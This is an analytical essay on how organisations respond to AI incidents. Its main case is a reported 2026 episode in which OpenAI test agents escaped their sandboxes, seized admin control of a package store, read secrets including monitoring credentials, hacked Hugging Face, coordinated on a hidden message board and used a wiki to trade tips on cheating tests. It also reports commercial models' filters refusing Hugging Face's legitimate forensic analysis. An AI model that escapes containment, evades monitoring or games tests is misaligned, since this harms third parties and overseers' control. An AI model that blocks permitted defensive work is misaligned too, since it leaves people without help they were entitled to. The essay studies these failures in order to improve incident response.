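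The error had already appeared in an official letter. On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the agent had meant "to steal an answer key". They said they were relying on public reporting, which was nearly all the information they had.

Their letter asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, from its internal reviews to earlier intrusions by its agents, and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. It also asked OpenAI to stop all tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. The demand to preserve records was sensible because it placed little burden on OpenAI and lost records might be impossible to recover. The demand to stop testing was more drastic because developers use these tests to find out how dangerous a model is, though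 the letter set a condition for resuming them.

The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), announced on 24 August, contains 16 requests and covers all documents relating to the intrusion, including when and how OpenAI became aware of it. One request requires OpenAI to identify every employee who has ever raised a concern about the safety of model testing, and another requires the related documents. The list of employees would clearly be useful to investigators, but requesting it could do some harm, because engineers who expect to appear on a future list may raise concerns in conversation instead of in writing.

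It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI's delay caused. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) complains of a "complete lack of oversight and transparency", so the states held the silence against the company. But most of their letter is about the intrusion itself. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls it an "AI lab leak" and asks whether unsafe products broke the state's consumer-protection law, which a faster report would not have answered.

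Publication did not end the inquiries either. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California opened an investigation in September and served its own subpoena about a month later. A company that expects immunity in return for candour will be disappointed, and may say less next time. OpenAI's better reason to publish early was that other people needed the information.

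OpenAI's report also omitted details such as the exact prompt its researchers had given the agents. The company did not respond when Forlini asked about this, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was protecting a trade secret or thought the prompt was unimportant.

### The case for temporary secrecy

Some information does more harm than good if it comes out early. If a researcher announced a serious flaw in widely used software before a fix existed, attackers could exploit it. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the researcher tells the software's maintainers privately, and both sides withhold the details until the maintainers have a fix ready. Many researchers set a deadline for publishing, often 90 days, so that the maintainers can't delay the fix indefinitely.

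Under this kind of secrecy, unlike Cruise's, the people who can repair the flaw hear about it first, and everyone else hears on a date the parties have agreed on. An AI developer could similarly withhold how an agent got out until it had closed the gap, while still telling the owners of every affected service the same day what to check.

PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language behind about 70% of websites, made it harder to withhold information. Tredger (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* that researchers had suspected a problem in 2024 but could not see how anyone would exploit it. In 2026 the security firm Calif, with the help of OpenAI's models, found a way for an attacker to run code on a vulnerable server without logging in.

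Calif reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, and the two spent months getting fixes to the largest hosting companies before a public release planned for 21 October. The details leaked a day early (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). Somebody may have known about the flaws even sooner, because Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempt to use them to 17 October.

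Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, still judges that the secrecy "largely held" and probably saved many servers. That seems right for the months before October, though Whittaker also credits luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. The early attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. If AI makes such flaws easier to find independently, long secrecy becomes riskier, and maintainers will have to fix them faster.

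### PHP2Shell: panic or prudence?

*PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026), whose subtitle asks whether the industry overreacted, reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites after the vulnerability became public. Banks and airlines in Japan took services offline. The feared wave of break-ins did not follow. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts within about a day, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said the agency had expected the attackers to move much faster.

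Five days after the release, no mass attack had yet occurred. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that one set of decoy servers and sensors had logged more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries. On another set, a researcher recorded 35 successful break-ins, but he had configured those servers to be easy targets.

The quiet outcome does not show that the restrictions were a mistake. They might even have contributed to it, since nobody can break into a server that is offline. But the difficulty of the attack probably mattered more, because most attempts on the decoys seem to have failed too, even though the decoys were online and deliberately exposed.

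The sites' managers should be judged by what they knew on 21 October. They knew that the flaws were severe and that the details had leaked. They could check whether they ran a vulnerable version of PHP, but not whether criminals already had a working attack. One security researcher said his team had built one in less than a day. Security firms were advising people to consider going offline until they could install the fix. A milder option was to switch off certain kinds of file upload, but Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes a PHP developer who implied that he had inside knowledge and said that only the update would work.

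Suppose a few hours offline would cost a site $200,000 and a break-in would cost it $10 million. Going offline is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above about 2%, and a manager could easily have put the risk higher than that on the first day. Going offline was also easy to reverse, so it was prudent for a site that ran vulnerable software and came back once it had updated.

The answer is less clear for the banks. Much of the harm from an outage fell on their customers, and if several banks go offline together, people can't switch to another one, so each closure does more harm than it would alone. A bank that closed without first checking whether it used PHP, or stayed closed after updating, would have been closer to panic. There is no public evidence of whether any bank did either.

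The clearest error of that week came on 23 October, when Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell. Two days later it withdrew the statement because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in. It deserves some credit for correcting itself so quickly, but it could have said at first that nobody knew the cause yet.

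### Saying what nobody knows yet

Officials and managers often avoid admitting uncertainty because they expect to lose trust, but experiments suggest that the loss is small. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one run on the BBC News website. People read facts such as unemployment figures, with or without a statement of how uncertain the facts were. A numerical range lowered trust in the figure and its source only slightly, if at all. Vague wording, such as saying that the number could be higher or lower, lowered trust more.

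When the facts change, false certainty seems to damage trust more than admitted uncertainty does. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Eleonore Batteux and colleagues gave people either a confident or an openly uncertain announcement about a vaccine, then gave them conflicting information. Trust fell further among those who had read the confident version. A company that calls an incident "contained" on the first day risks the same loss of trust.

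Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation reveals its own bad news before a journalist does. Studies usually find that people consider organisations that do this more credible than those that wait for the journalist. Many of these studies use invented companies and student volunteers, who have lost nothing and have no reason to sue, so Alabama's attorney general may be harder to persuade.

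The crisis manual of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advises officials to say what they know, what they don't know and what they are doing to find out. Cruise could have done this at midnight on 2 October by saying that its car had hit a woman whom another driver had thrown into its path, and that it was still working out what the car did next. That would have corrected the false story about the Nissan without creating another false one.

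For an AI incident, the first statement also has to be useful to engineers elsewhere. They can start checking from a list of the affected services and passwords, even if nobody knows why the agent was there, but not from "We are investigating unusual activity." We can't tell from the experiments how those engineers would react, because reading an uncertain unemployment figure is very different from hearing that a stranger's agent may be inside your network, which will lead some people to shut systems down.

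## How one reaction provokes the next

When a company suddenly shuts down a service, or a government puts its forces on alert, outsiders see the action but not the reason. Precautions often look like preparations for an attack. A company that fears an intruder may cut links to its partners, change its passwords and stop answering questions. A company about to accuse one of those partners might do the same. If a partner then protects itself in the same way, the first company has a new reason to worry.

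### Reciprocal fear

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) imagines a man who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same.

The same problem can arise between companies. In a hypothetical case, two companies, Ash and Birch, have AI agents that rely on each other's services. After an unexplained fault, each company can either hold back or act by cutting the other off and publicly accusing it.

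| | Birch holds back | Birch acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ash holds back | 10 each | Ash −10, Birch 8 |
| Ash acts | Ash 8, Birch −10 | 0 each |

Both companies do best if both hold back. But if Ash thinks Birch will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q − 10(1 − q) to Ash, and acting is worth 8q. Holding back is better only if q is above 10/12, or about 83%. This is the action threshold again. Acting needlessly lowers Ash's payoff by 2 and failing to act when necessary lowers it by 10, so Ash should act if the chance that Birch will act is above 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%.

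Suppose Ash starts 95% sure that Birch is harmless. Holding back is worth 9.0 and acting is worth 7.6, so Ash holds back. Then Birch changes all its passwords without explanation, and Ash's confidence falls to 80%. Holding back is now worth 6.0 and acting is worth 6.4, so Ash acts, although it still thinks Birch is probably harmless.

Unlike a stuck valve, Birch can work out what Ash is thinking. If Birch realises that its password change has frightened Ash, it expects Ash to act, so it acts too. Both companies then get nothing, and Ash has lost an outcome worth 6.0 by trying to gain an extra 0.4.

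Fear does not always escalate in this way. In Schelling's simplest model, each side has a known chance of attacking by mistake or out of irrationality. If both chances are below a threshold, both sides hold back and their mutual worry adds no further risk. If either is even slightly above it, both sides are certain to attack. With Ash and Birch's figures, a 15% chance of a mistaken attack stays at 15%, while a 20% chance becomes a certainty. The model assumes that both sides know the payoffs and reason perfectly, which frightened executives won't. But Schelling also thought that people might vaguely feel a situation was explosive and "respond by exploding", without calculating anything.

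Two remedies follow from these numbers. If acting alone were worth 0 to Ash instead of 8, it would need to be only 50% sure of Birch to hold back. The same would be true if Ash had a good backup, so that it would lose 2 instead of 10 if cut off without warning. Schelling compares the first remedy to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because neither can steal from a vault that needs both keys. The second remedy resembles having missiles that could survive a first strike, so that a government has less need to react quickly to a possible false alarm.

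Schelling also considers how fear can build gradually as each side becomes readier to act on its own alarms. A more sensitive alarm makes a mistaken attack more likely, so the other side grows more nervous and makes its own alarm more sensitive. Depending on the numbers, the two sides may settle down or keep provoking each other. Both would be safer with less sensitive alarms, but an agreement to reduce sensitivity would be hard to check because much depends on how long the people in charge will wait to be sure before acting.

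Schelling mentions work by Arthur Lee Burns on how a troublemaker could start a war between two suspicious states with an act that either might blame on the other. An AI agent that nobody can trace could do the same by accident.

### How a small doubt spreads

Ash and Birch knew each other's payoffs, but governments usually don't. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments that must each decide whether to arm without knowing how much of a burden arming would be for the other. Nearly all governments in the model would prefer that neither side armed. A few find the burden so small that they will arm whatever the other does.

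Suppose a government's cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80. A government loses 100 if it is unarmed against an armed rival, and being the only one armed is worth 4. A government whose cost is below 4 is aggressive and always arms, and there is a 5% chance that the rival is one of these. That risk is enough to make any government with a cost below 8.8 arm as a precaution, which raises the chance of facing an armed rival to 11%. Governments with slightly higher costs then have reason to arm too. As each government follows the reasoning further, the chance rises to 18%, 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%, so every government arms, whatever its cost.

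For arming to keep spreading, F(c) × d must be at least c for every possible cost of arming c, where F(c) is the share of governments with costs below c and d is the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival. In other words, at each step there must be enough governments slightly keener to arm than the next ones to frighten those into arming too. If few governments have low costs, the spread can stop early. It can also stop if everyone knows what one side wants, because it depends on mutual distrust.

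Talking can help even though either side can lie. In one outcome of the model, fairly tough governments say that they are tough, because they care most about knowing what the other side will do. Peaceful governments and truly aggressive ones both send friendly messages. If the aggressive ones are rare enough, two friendly messages nearly always come from two peaceful governments, neither of which arms. Talking can then reduce the chance of an arms race from 100% to nearly zero.

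Baliga and Sjöström point out that talk does not solve the problem if the danger comes from a faulty warning system rather than doubts about motives, or if striking first brings a large advantage. The first limit matters a good deal for AI because a developer may not know what its own agents have done. If Hugging Face had asked OpenAI in mid-July 2026 whether OpenAI's agents had attacked it, OpenAI might have sincerely but wrongly said no.

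### Alerts that ratchet upward

These models treat each side as a single mind making one decision, whereas real alerts consist of thousands of orders. Bracken's article *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, adapted from his 1983 book *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, compares Cold War nuclear forces with the European armies of 1914, which had prepared interlocking plans for calling up and moving troops. Once one country started, its neighbours had to start too or risk being caught unready. Bracken compares the alerts to ratchets, because each one raised the tension and none could easily lower it.

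The comparison with 1914 is worrying because the mobilisation plans worked as designed. But historians still disagree about how far those plans caused the war and how far some leaders wanted one, so 1914 is a less clear example than Bracken implies.

By the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union had sensors monitoring each other's forces and warning systems so closely that Bracken thought the two arsenals had in some respects become one system. If one side moved its bombers as a precaution, the other would notice almost at once and might see a threat. In April 1978, two Soviet submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast. The United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and moved aircraft to other airfields, partly to show that it had noticed. The Soviet Union apparently detected this, and the submarines soon returned to their usual positions.

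That case counts against the ratchet, at least in peacetime. Bracken accepts that the checks worked well against isolated faults, and worries more about several signals arriving together during a crisis. On the night of 5 November 1956, while Britain and France were fighting Egypt and the Soviet Union was crushing a revolt in Hungary, American officials received four alarming reports:

- unidentified jets were flying over Turkey;
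- 100 Soviet fighters were over Syria;
- something had shot down a British bomber there;
- a Soviet fleet was leaving the Black Sea.

The reported jets were swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president, the bomber had a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a planned exercise. Each report was fairly easy to explain, but their timing made them look like parts of one plan. A White House aide, General Andrew Goodpaster, reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's war plan, which then meant all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

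A headquarters that watches more places will see more coincidences, and so will a company that monitors more agents. During an AI incident, staff will probably look harder than usual for oddities. They will find some, and may treat them as further evidence of an attack.

### Tight coupling and the flash crash

Responders can break a chain like this only if they have time to step in. In Perrow's theory of accidents, a system is tightly coupled when it allows little delay, slack or substitution, so that a failure in one part quickly reaches the next. *Accidents, Normal* gives a university as an example of a loosely coupled system, since it can find another teacher or reverse a bad decision. Military early warning is tightly coupled and also complex, meaning that its parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw.

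Managers of a tightly coupled system need quick decisions from the top, where people can see the whole system. If the system is also complex, they need the people closest to the equipment to decide, because those people have the best chance of understanding a strange fault. Perrow found no clear way to have both. In an AI incident, the executive who can stop everything and the engineer who knows what is wrong will often be different people.

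The flash crash of 6 May 2010 showed how quickly cautious reactions can add up in American financial markets. Worries about European debt had already unsettled investors. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company began selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to the regulators' report, as summarised in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the company's program was set to make up 9% of recent trading, whatever the price.

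High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and resold them, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The fund's program responded to the extra trading by selling faster, although there were few real buyers.

The contracts fell by 5.1% in 13 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concludes from detailed trading records that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, then rose by 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

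The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, so the recovery can't be explained by the original seller stopping. This makes it more likely that the pause helped, though there is no way to test what would have happened without it. The pause may also have worked because there was no real disaster to discover. A committee advising the regulators thought a five-second pause might be too short if important news had caused the fall, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

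Automatic pauses helped to cause a second crisis, in individual shares. As prices dropped, many trading firms' systems stopped automatically so that staff could check what was happening. The staff wondered whether their data were wrong, and some feared a "cataclysmic event" they had not yet heard about. Many firms offered to buy less, and a significant number withdrew completely. With so few firms still trading, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. These prices came from placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use.

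Each firm acted reasonably in stopping to check the data, and few seem to have panicked. They made the fall worse because they all withdrew at the same time, without knowing what the others were doing. The exchange's pause applied to everyone in that market, lasted a known time and ended for everyone at once. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more pauses of this kind, with an agreed procedure for reopening.

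If many companies cut off a shared AI supplier on the same morning, each would be protecting itself, but the supplier's remaining customers might take the departures as proof of a disaster. Automatic blocking makes simultaneous cutoffs more likely, because one security firm's warning could lead thousands of networks to block an address before anyone had checked the warning.

The comparison with markets has limits. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the strangest trades, but nobody can cancel a public accusation or a military alert in the same way. But AI incidents usually unfold over hours or days, so people have more chances to intervene. The world may also be less tightly coupled than people fear. Perrow notes that many computers failed when the year 2000 arrived, but the failures did not combine into a catastrophe.

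### An invented incident, step by step

The following incident is invented. An American company called Halyard sells AI agents that schedule cargo at ports in 40 countries. At 2 a.m. one Monday, agents at three ports start requesting records of naval traffic, which they have never used. A software update has mistakenly widened their searches, but nobody knows this yet. An executive who fears that someone has hijacked the agents shuts them down at every port.

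Halyard's lawyers approve a statement that mentions only "a technical issue". By noon, people online are claiming that Washington ordered the shutdown. One of the affected countries is in a dispute with the United States, whose navy happens to be holding an exercise nearby. The country's government suspects that the shutdown is the first step in a blockade and puts its forces on alert. American analysts start asking why.

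| Link | Mechanism | Observation that would have stopped it | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly to shutdown | The executive assumes an attack and uses the widest switch | Only the three ports with the new update had the problem | Fairly strong: the June 2026 order against Anthropic also removed a model in which nobody had reported the flaw |
| Shutdown to silence | Lawyers fear liability and staff are unsure of the facts | By 4 a.m., logs showed that no cargo data had left the ports, which Halyard could safely have announced | Strong for companies in general: Cruise left out facts that its staff knew |
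| Silence to rumour | People use whatever explanation is available | Halyard's records showed that its own executive had ordered the shutdown | Moderate: a false account of the Hugging Face attack spread before OpenAI's full report, though earlier publication might not have stopped it |
| Rumour to foreign suspicion | Reciprocal fear, and a coincidence that looks like a plan | American ports had lost their agents at the same minute | Weak for AI: the best support comes from 1956 and from models |
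| Suspicion to a second alert | Each side sees the other's precaution as a threat | The navy had announced its exercise months earlier and its ships had not changed course | Weak and mixed: 1914 supports it, April 1978 does not |

Halyard had the first three observations and could have published them by breakfast. The foreign government could have checked the last two itself, but it would have had to look for evidence that the shutdown was innocent while preparing for the possibility that it wasn't. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises offer only slight support for the fourth link, because although players did suspect China, the scenario prompted them to.

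A long chain of reactions is unlikely if each link is fairly unlikely and fails for its own reasons. If, to use made-up numbers, each of the five links had a 30% chance of holding, about one such anomaly in 400 would lead to the whole chain. But the links are not independent. During an international crisis, executives are more nervous, governments share less and foreigners are quicker to suspect a plot. If that raised every link to 70%, about 17% of anomalies would lead to the whole chain. A record of harmless incidents in calm years is therefore weak evidence of what would happen in a tense one.

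### Has a real AI incident gone this far?

None of the best-documented AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 included the whole chain of reactions. At Alibaba, engineers traced the strange traffic to their own agent, and no outsider is known to have reacted during their investigation.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 went further, with an unknown attacker, halted tests, a five-day gap before OpenAI took responsibility, a false press story, and legal demands based partly on that story. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) reported on 23 July that the White House was following the incident. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported that the FBI declined to comment on it.

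But there is no public sign that any government blamed another or put its forces on alert. The best-known foreign connection is that Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate and contain the attack, as *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports.

The June order against Anthropic came closer to the last links in the chain. Politicians in Europe responded by renewing calls for AI that no foreign government could switch off, which may be costly but is not hostile. However, the order began with a report of a flaw rather than unexplained behavior by an AI system in live use, so the first link was missing.

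Governments may have reacted to these incidents in ways they have not made public. The Hugging Face case was also an easy test of the foreign links, because the attacker and the victim were companies that could talk to each other, and OpenAI came forward within days. Those five days could have gone very differently if a Chinese laboratory's agents had attacked an American laboratory, but there is no documented AI incident that shows what would happen in such a case.

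## Warnings that were ignored

In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble nearly eight weeks before the company began stopping the tests for good, but the work had continued apart from a short break in early July. This is the best-documented AI incident of the year, and it counts against the view that panic is the main danger, because OpenAI had not overreacted before the break-in.

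### What OpenAI's staff saw

OpenAI was training and testing agents on isolated computers, many of which were not supposed to give them internet access. One test, ExploitGym, measures how well an agent can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to see what its models could do. The agents got the software they needed from Artifactory, a package store inside the company's network. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

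| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
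| 4 to 7 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out Artifactory, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | They took it offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by unknown AI agents | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged odd activity involving Artifactory's access rights | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
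| 20 July | Credentials that the agents had collected matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test entirely |

OpenAI has not explained what the team did with its observation in May. The team could tell from the internet access, without estimating any probabilities, that the isolation had already failed. The message board may not have seemed alarming, since OpenAI trains some agents to work together.

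The June decision is the hardest to defend. The responders correctly worked out that agents in a hacking test were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to move through the network, so they knew the cause and only had to judge how serious it was. OpenAI has not said why they thought the run could continue. They may have expected an agent in a hacking test to scan a network. Knowing that a test was under way would have helped in some of the false missile alarms, but here it may have reassured people about agents that had already gone beyond the test.

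The response in July was good by ordinary security standards. Within about a day the responders had taken the damaged system offline, kept a copy of its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and started a replacement. They reported the software flaw to its maker on 6 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. The tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents were on the internet again. The responders had fixed the flaw the agents had used but had not dealt with the agents' habit of looking for flaws.

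OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call staff had seen it in June. This is hard to check because, as Forlini reports, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so what outsiders know about the earlier decisions comes mainly from the company. OpenAI's account is easier to believe because it is unflattering, but it may be incomplete.

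There may have been another warning. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how agents spent about two months using a nearly abandoned programming wiki to swap tips on cheating in tests. They made more than 15,000 edits, and the wiki's moderators began deleting their pages in June. Independent researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that its staff had noticed and stepped in. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the episode. The company confirmed it only after Reuters reported it, and did not say when it had found out.

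### Hugging Face and the unknown attacker

Hugging Face had a harder problem because it did not know who was attacking it. The agents compromised its systems between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published that Thursday, says the company fixed the flaws that let the intruders in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution, hired outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement. The FBI was involved before OpenAI made the connection, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

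These steps were drastic, but Hugging Face did not take them in a panic. It had firm evidence of an intrusion, and it rebuilt only machines that the intruders had reached. Replacing a password that nobody has stolen takes a little time and does no lasting harm.

Hugging Face said in its disclosure that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, and that the company did not know which model was behind it. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an openly available model with no restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, since the agents ran on OpenAI's own models in an internal test. But Hugging Face had accused nobody, so the mistake did no harm. Customers could still follow its advice to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

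The investigation set off a false alarm when Hugging Face used AI models to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. It first tried commercial models, which Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one.

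Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers, and says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The refusals seem to have delayed it little, but a company without the computers or staff to run its own model might have lost much more time. Ordinary filters may be enough to explain the refusals. Anthropic had tightened Fable 5's filters a few weeks earlier so that the US government would lift its ban, but the older Opus model refused too.

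### How the companies found the connection

OpenAI's report dates its first inquiry to Hugging Face to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI staff. OpenAI was asking as a possible victim. Hugging Face had described a swarm of agents that seemed to run on security-research software and worked from many short-lived sandboxes. OpenAI was running something very similar, and few other organisations were. It could have quickly searched its own logs for traffic to Hugging Face without accusing anyone. But the people who contacted Hugging Face may not have known about the escapes in May and June.

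On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the company's research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's machines. Nobody had reason yet to link the alert to Hugging Face.

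The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on another company's service. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them because of its own break-in. While investigating that break-in, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Neither company could have matched this evidence alone. By 17 July at the latest, each had the half that the other lacked, though OpenAI had not yet looked for its half.

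OpenAI then widened its shutdown in stages:

- On 19 July it began stopping the ExploitGym runs already under way.
- On 20 July it blocked the test from running at all, cut its research sandboxes off from outside networks and blocked their access to Artifactory.
- By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models involved, and had locked away the weights.
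- On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, and of models derived from it.

The company sensibly started with the systems closest to the problem and widened the shutdown as evidence came in, which kept the early steps easy to justify while the facts were unclear. It is less clear why the last step took until 25 July, when the company had known since 20 July that its agents had probably attacked someone else. The list of what to stop also missed another version of the model, which staff found still running on 29 July.

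OpenAI was able to stop the tests once it decided to, so the problem for most of those eight weeks was that nobody had tried. Other developers may also have missed such behaviour. Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### Why people discount warnings

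The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed her best-known explanation for missed warnings by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned past a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had first found damage to such a seal in 1981, although the design assumed there would be none. They studied the damage and decided the seal had enough safety margin and a backup, so the flights continued. Worse damage followed on later flights, and the engineers found reasons to accept that too.

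Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People grow used to a departure from what they once considered safe until it seems normal. She found that the managers had mostly followed the rules, and that each decision had seemed reasonable given the previous one. Flights that came back safely also seemed to confirm that the damage was acceptable.

This may explain part of what happened at OpenAI. The company says its agents constantly find ways to cheat on their tasks, and it fixes the vast majority of the methods it sees. Staff who deal with cheating agents every week could easily have seen the message board as another case of cheating. But the engineers Vaughan studied had reviewed the same fault for more than four years, while OpenAI's staff had only a few weeks, and different people saw different parts of the problem.

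Her idea of "structural secrecy" fits OpenAI better. The term means that an organisation's divisions and reporting lines keep information from the people who need it, without anybody deciding to hide it. If OpenAI's account is right, the leaders in July were judging a broken package store, while colleagues knew that agents had already escaped from their sandboxes twice.

Alarm fatigue is a different problem, in which people receive so many false alarms that they respond more slowly or stop responding. The best evidence comes from hospitals. In 2014 Barbara Drew and colleagues reported that monitors for 461 intensive-care patients at a California hospital produced more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days, including about 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false. Researchers later filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that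 they took longer to respond if they had heard more unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours. The researchers could not fully rule out that the nurses were slower because they were busier at those times.

In laboratory experiments that James Bliss and colleagues published in 1995, most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. That can be disastrous when real dangers are rare, because most of them will be ignored. At the hypothetical company, 4.5% of the monitor's flags are right. If engineers there followed up only 4.5% of flags, without knowing which were real, they would ignore more than 95% of the real dangers.

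Nothing published suggests that alarm fatigue explains OpenAI's decision in June. The responders investigated the alert and traced it to the right source, but wrongly judged that what they had found could continue. Fewer false alarms would not have corrected that judgement, though they might have given staff more time to think.

Stopping work also costs money, and the people who order a stop may be blamed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report, says that two employees emailed top executives months before the breach. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the company could release its models on time. This suggests that the executives were worried about the release schedule, but it does not show that the on-call staff in June had a release date in mind.

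The decision to halt a run can depend on whose losses staff count. Suppose, using invented figures, that halting the June run for a few days would have cost OpenAI $300,000, and that an escape would do $30 million of harm, of which OpenAI would bear $2 million. Staff who counted all the harm would halt the run if they thought the chance of an escape was above about 1%, but the threshold would rise to 13% if they counted only the company's share. Someone who put the chance at 5% would therefore let the run continue only if they ignored the harm to others. Either decision could be calm and well reasoned, but continuing would leave other people to bear most of the risk.

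### Does crying wolf make people stop listening?

People who oppose frequent warnings often argue that false alarms will make the public ignore a real warning. Tornado warnings are a good way to test this cry-wolf effect, because about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms and the share varies from place to place.

In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different records of false alarms. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common, after allowing for other differences such as storm strength. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, there were 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

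Later surveys asked people directly and found a less consistent pattern. Joseph Trainor and colleagues published a survey of 804 people in 2015. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to say they had taken protective action, but people's estimates of how often warnings were false did not match the true rates, so it is hard to see how the false alarms could have changed their behaviour. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues published four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter, and those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to do so.

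The studies measured either deaths, which depend on what people did, or survey answers, in which people may exaggerate how careful they were or would be. But Simmons and Sutter could not observe anyone's decisions, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways they did not measure, such as how easily people can reach a shelter. There is probably some cry-wolf effect among the public, but it is too uncertain to justify keeping quiet about a serious danger.

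Engineers who monitor AI agents might see dozens of alerts in a shift and soon learn how few of them matter, whereas a household may hear a few tornado warnings a year. The hospital studies are therefore a better guide to alarm fatigue among staff, and they give more reason for concern. The tornado surveys are more useful for predicting how customers would react to a false warning.

### How measures against panic can cause misses

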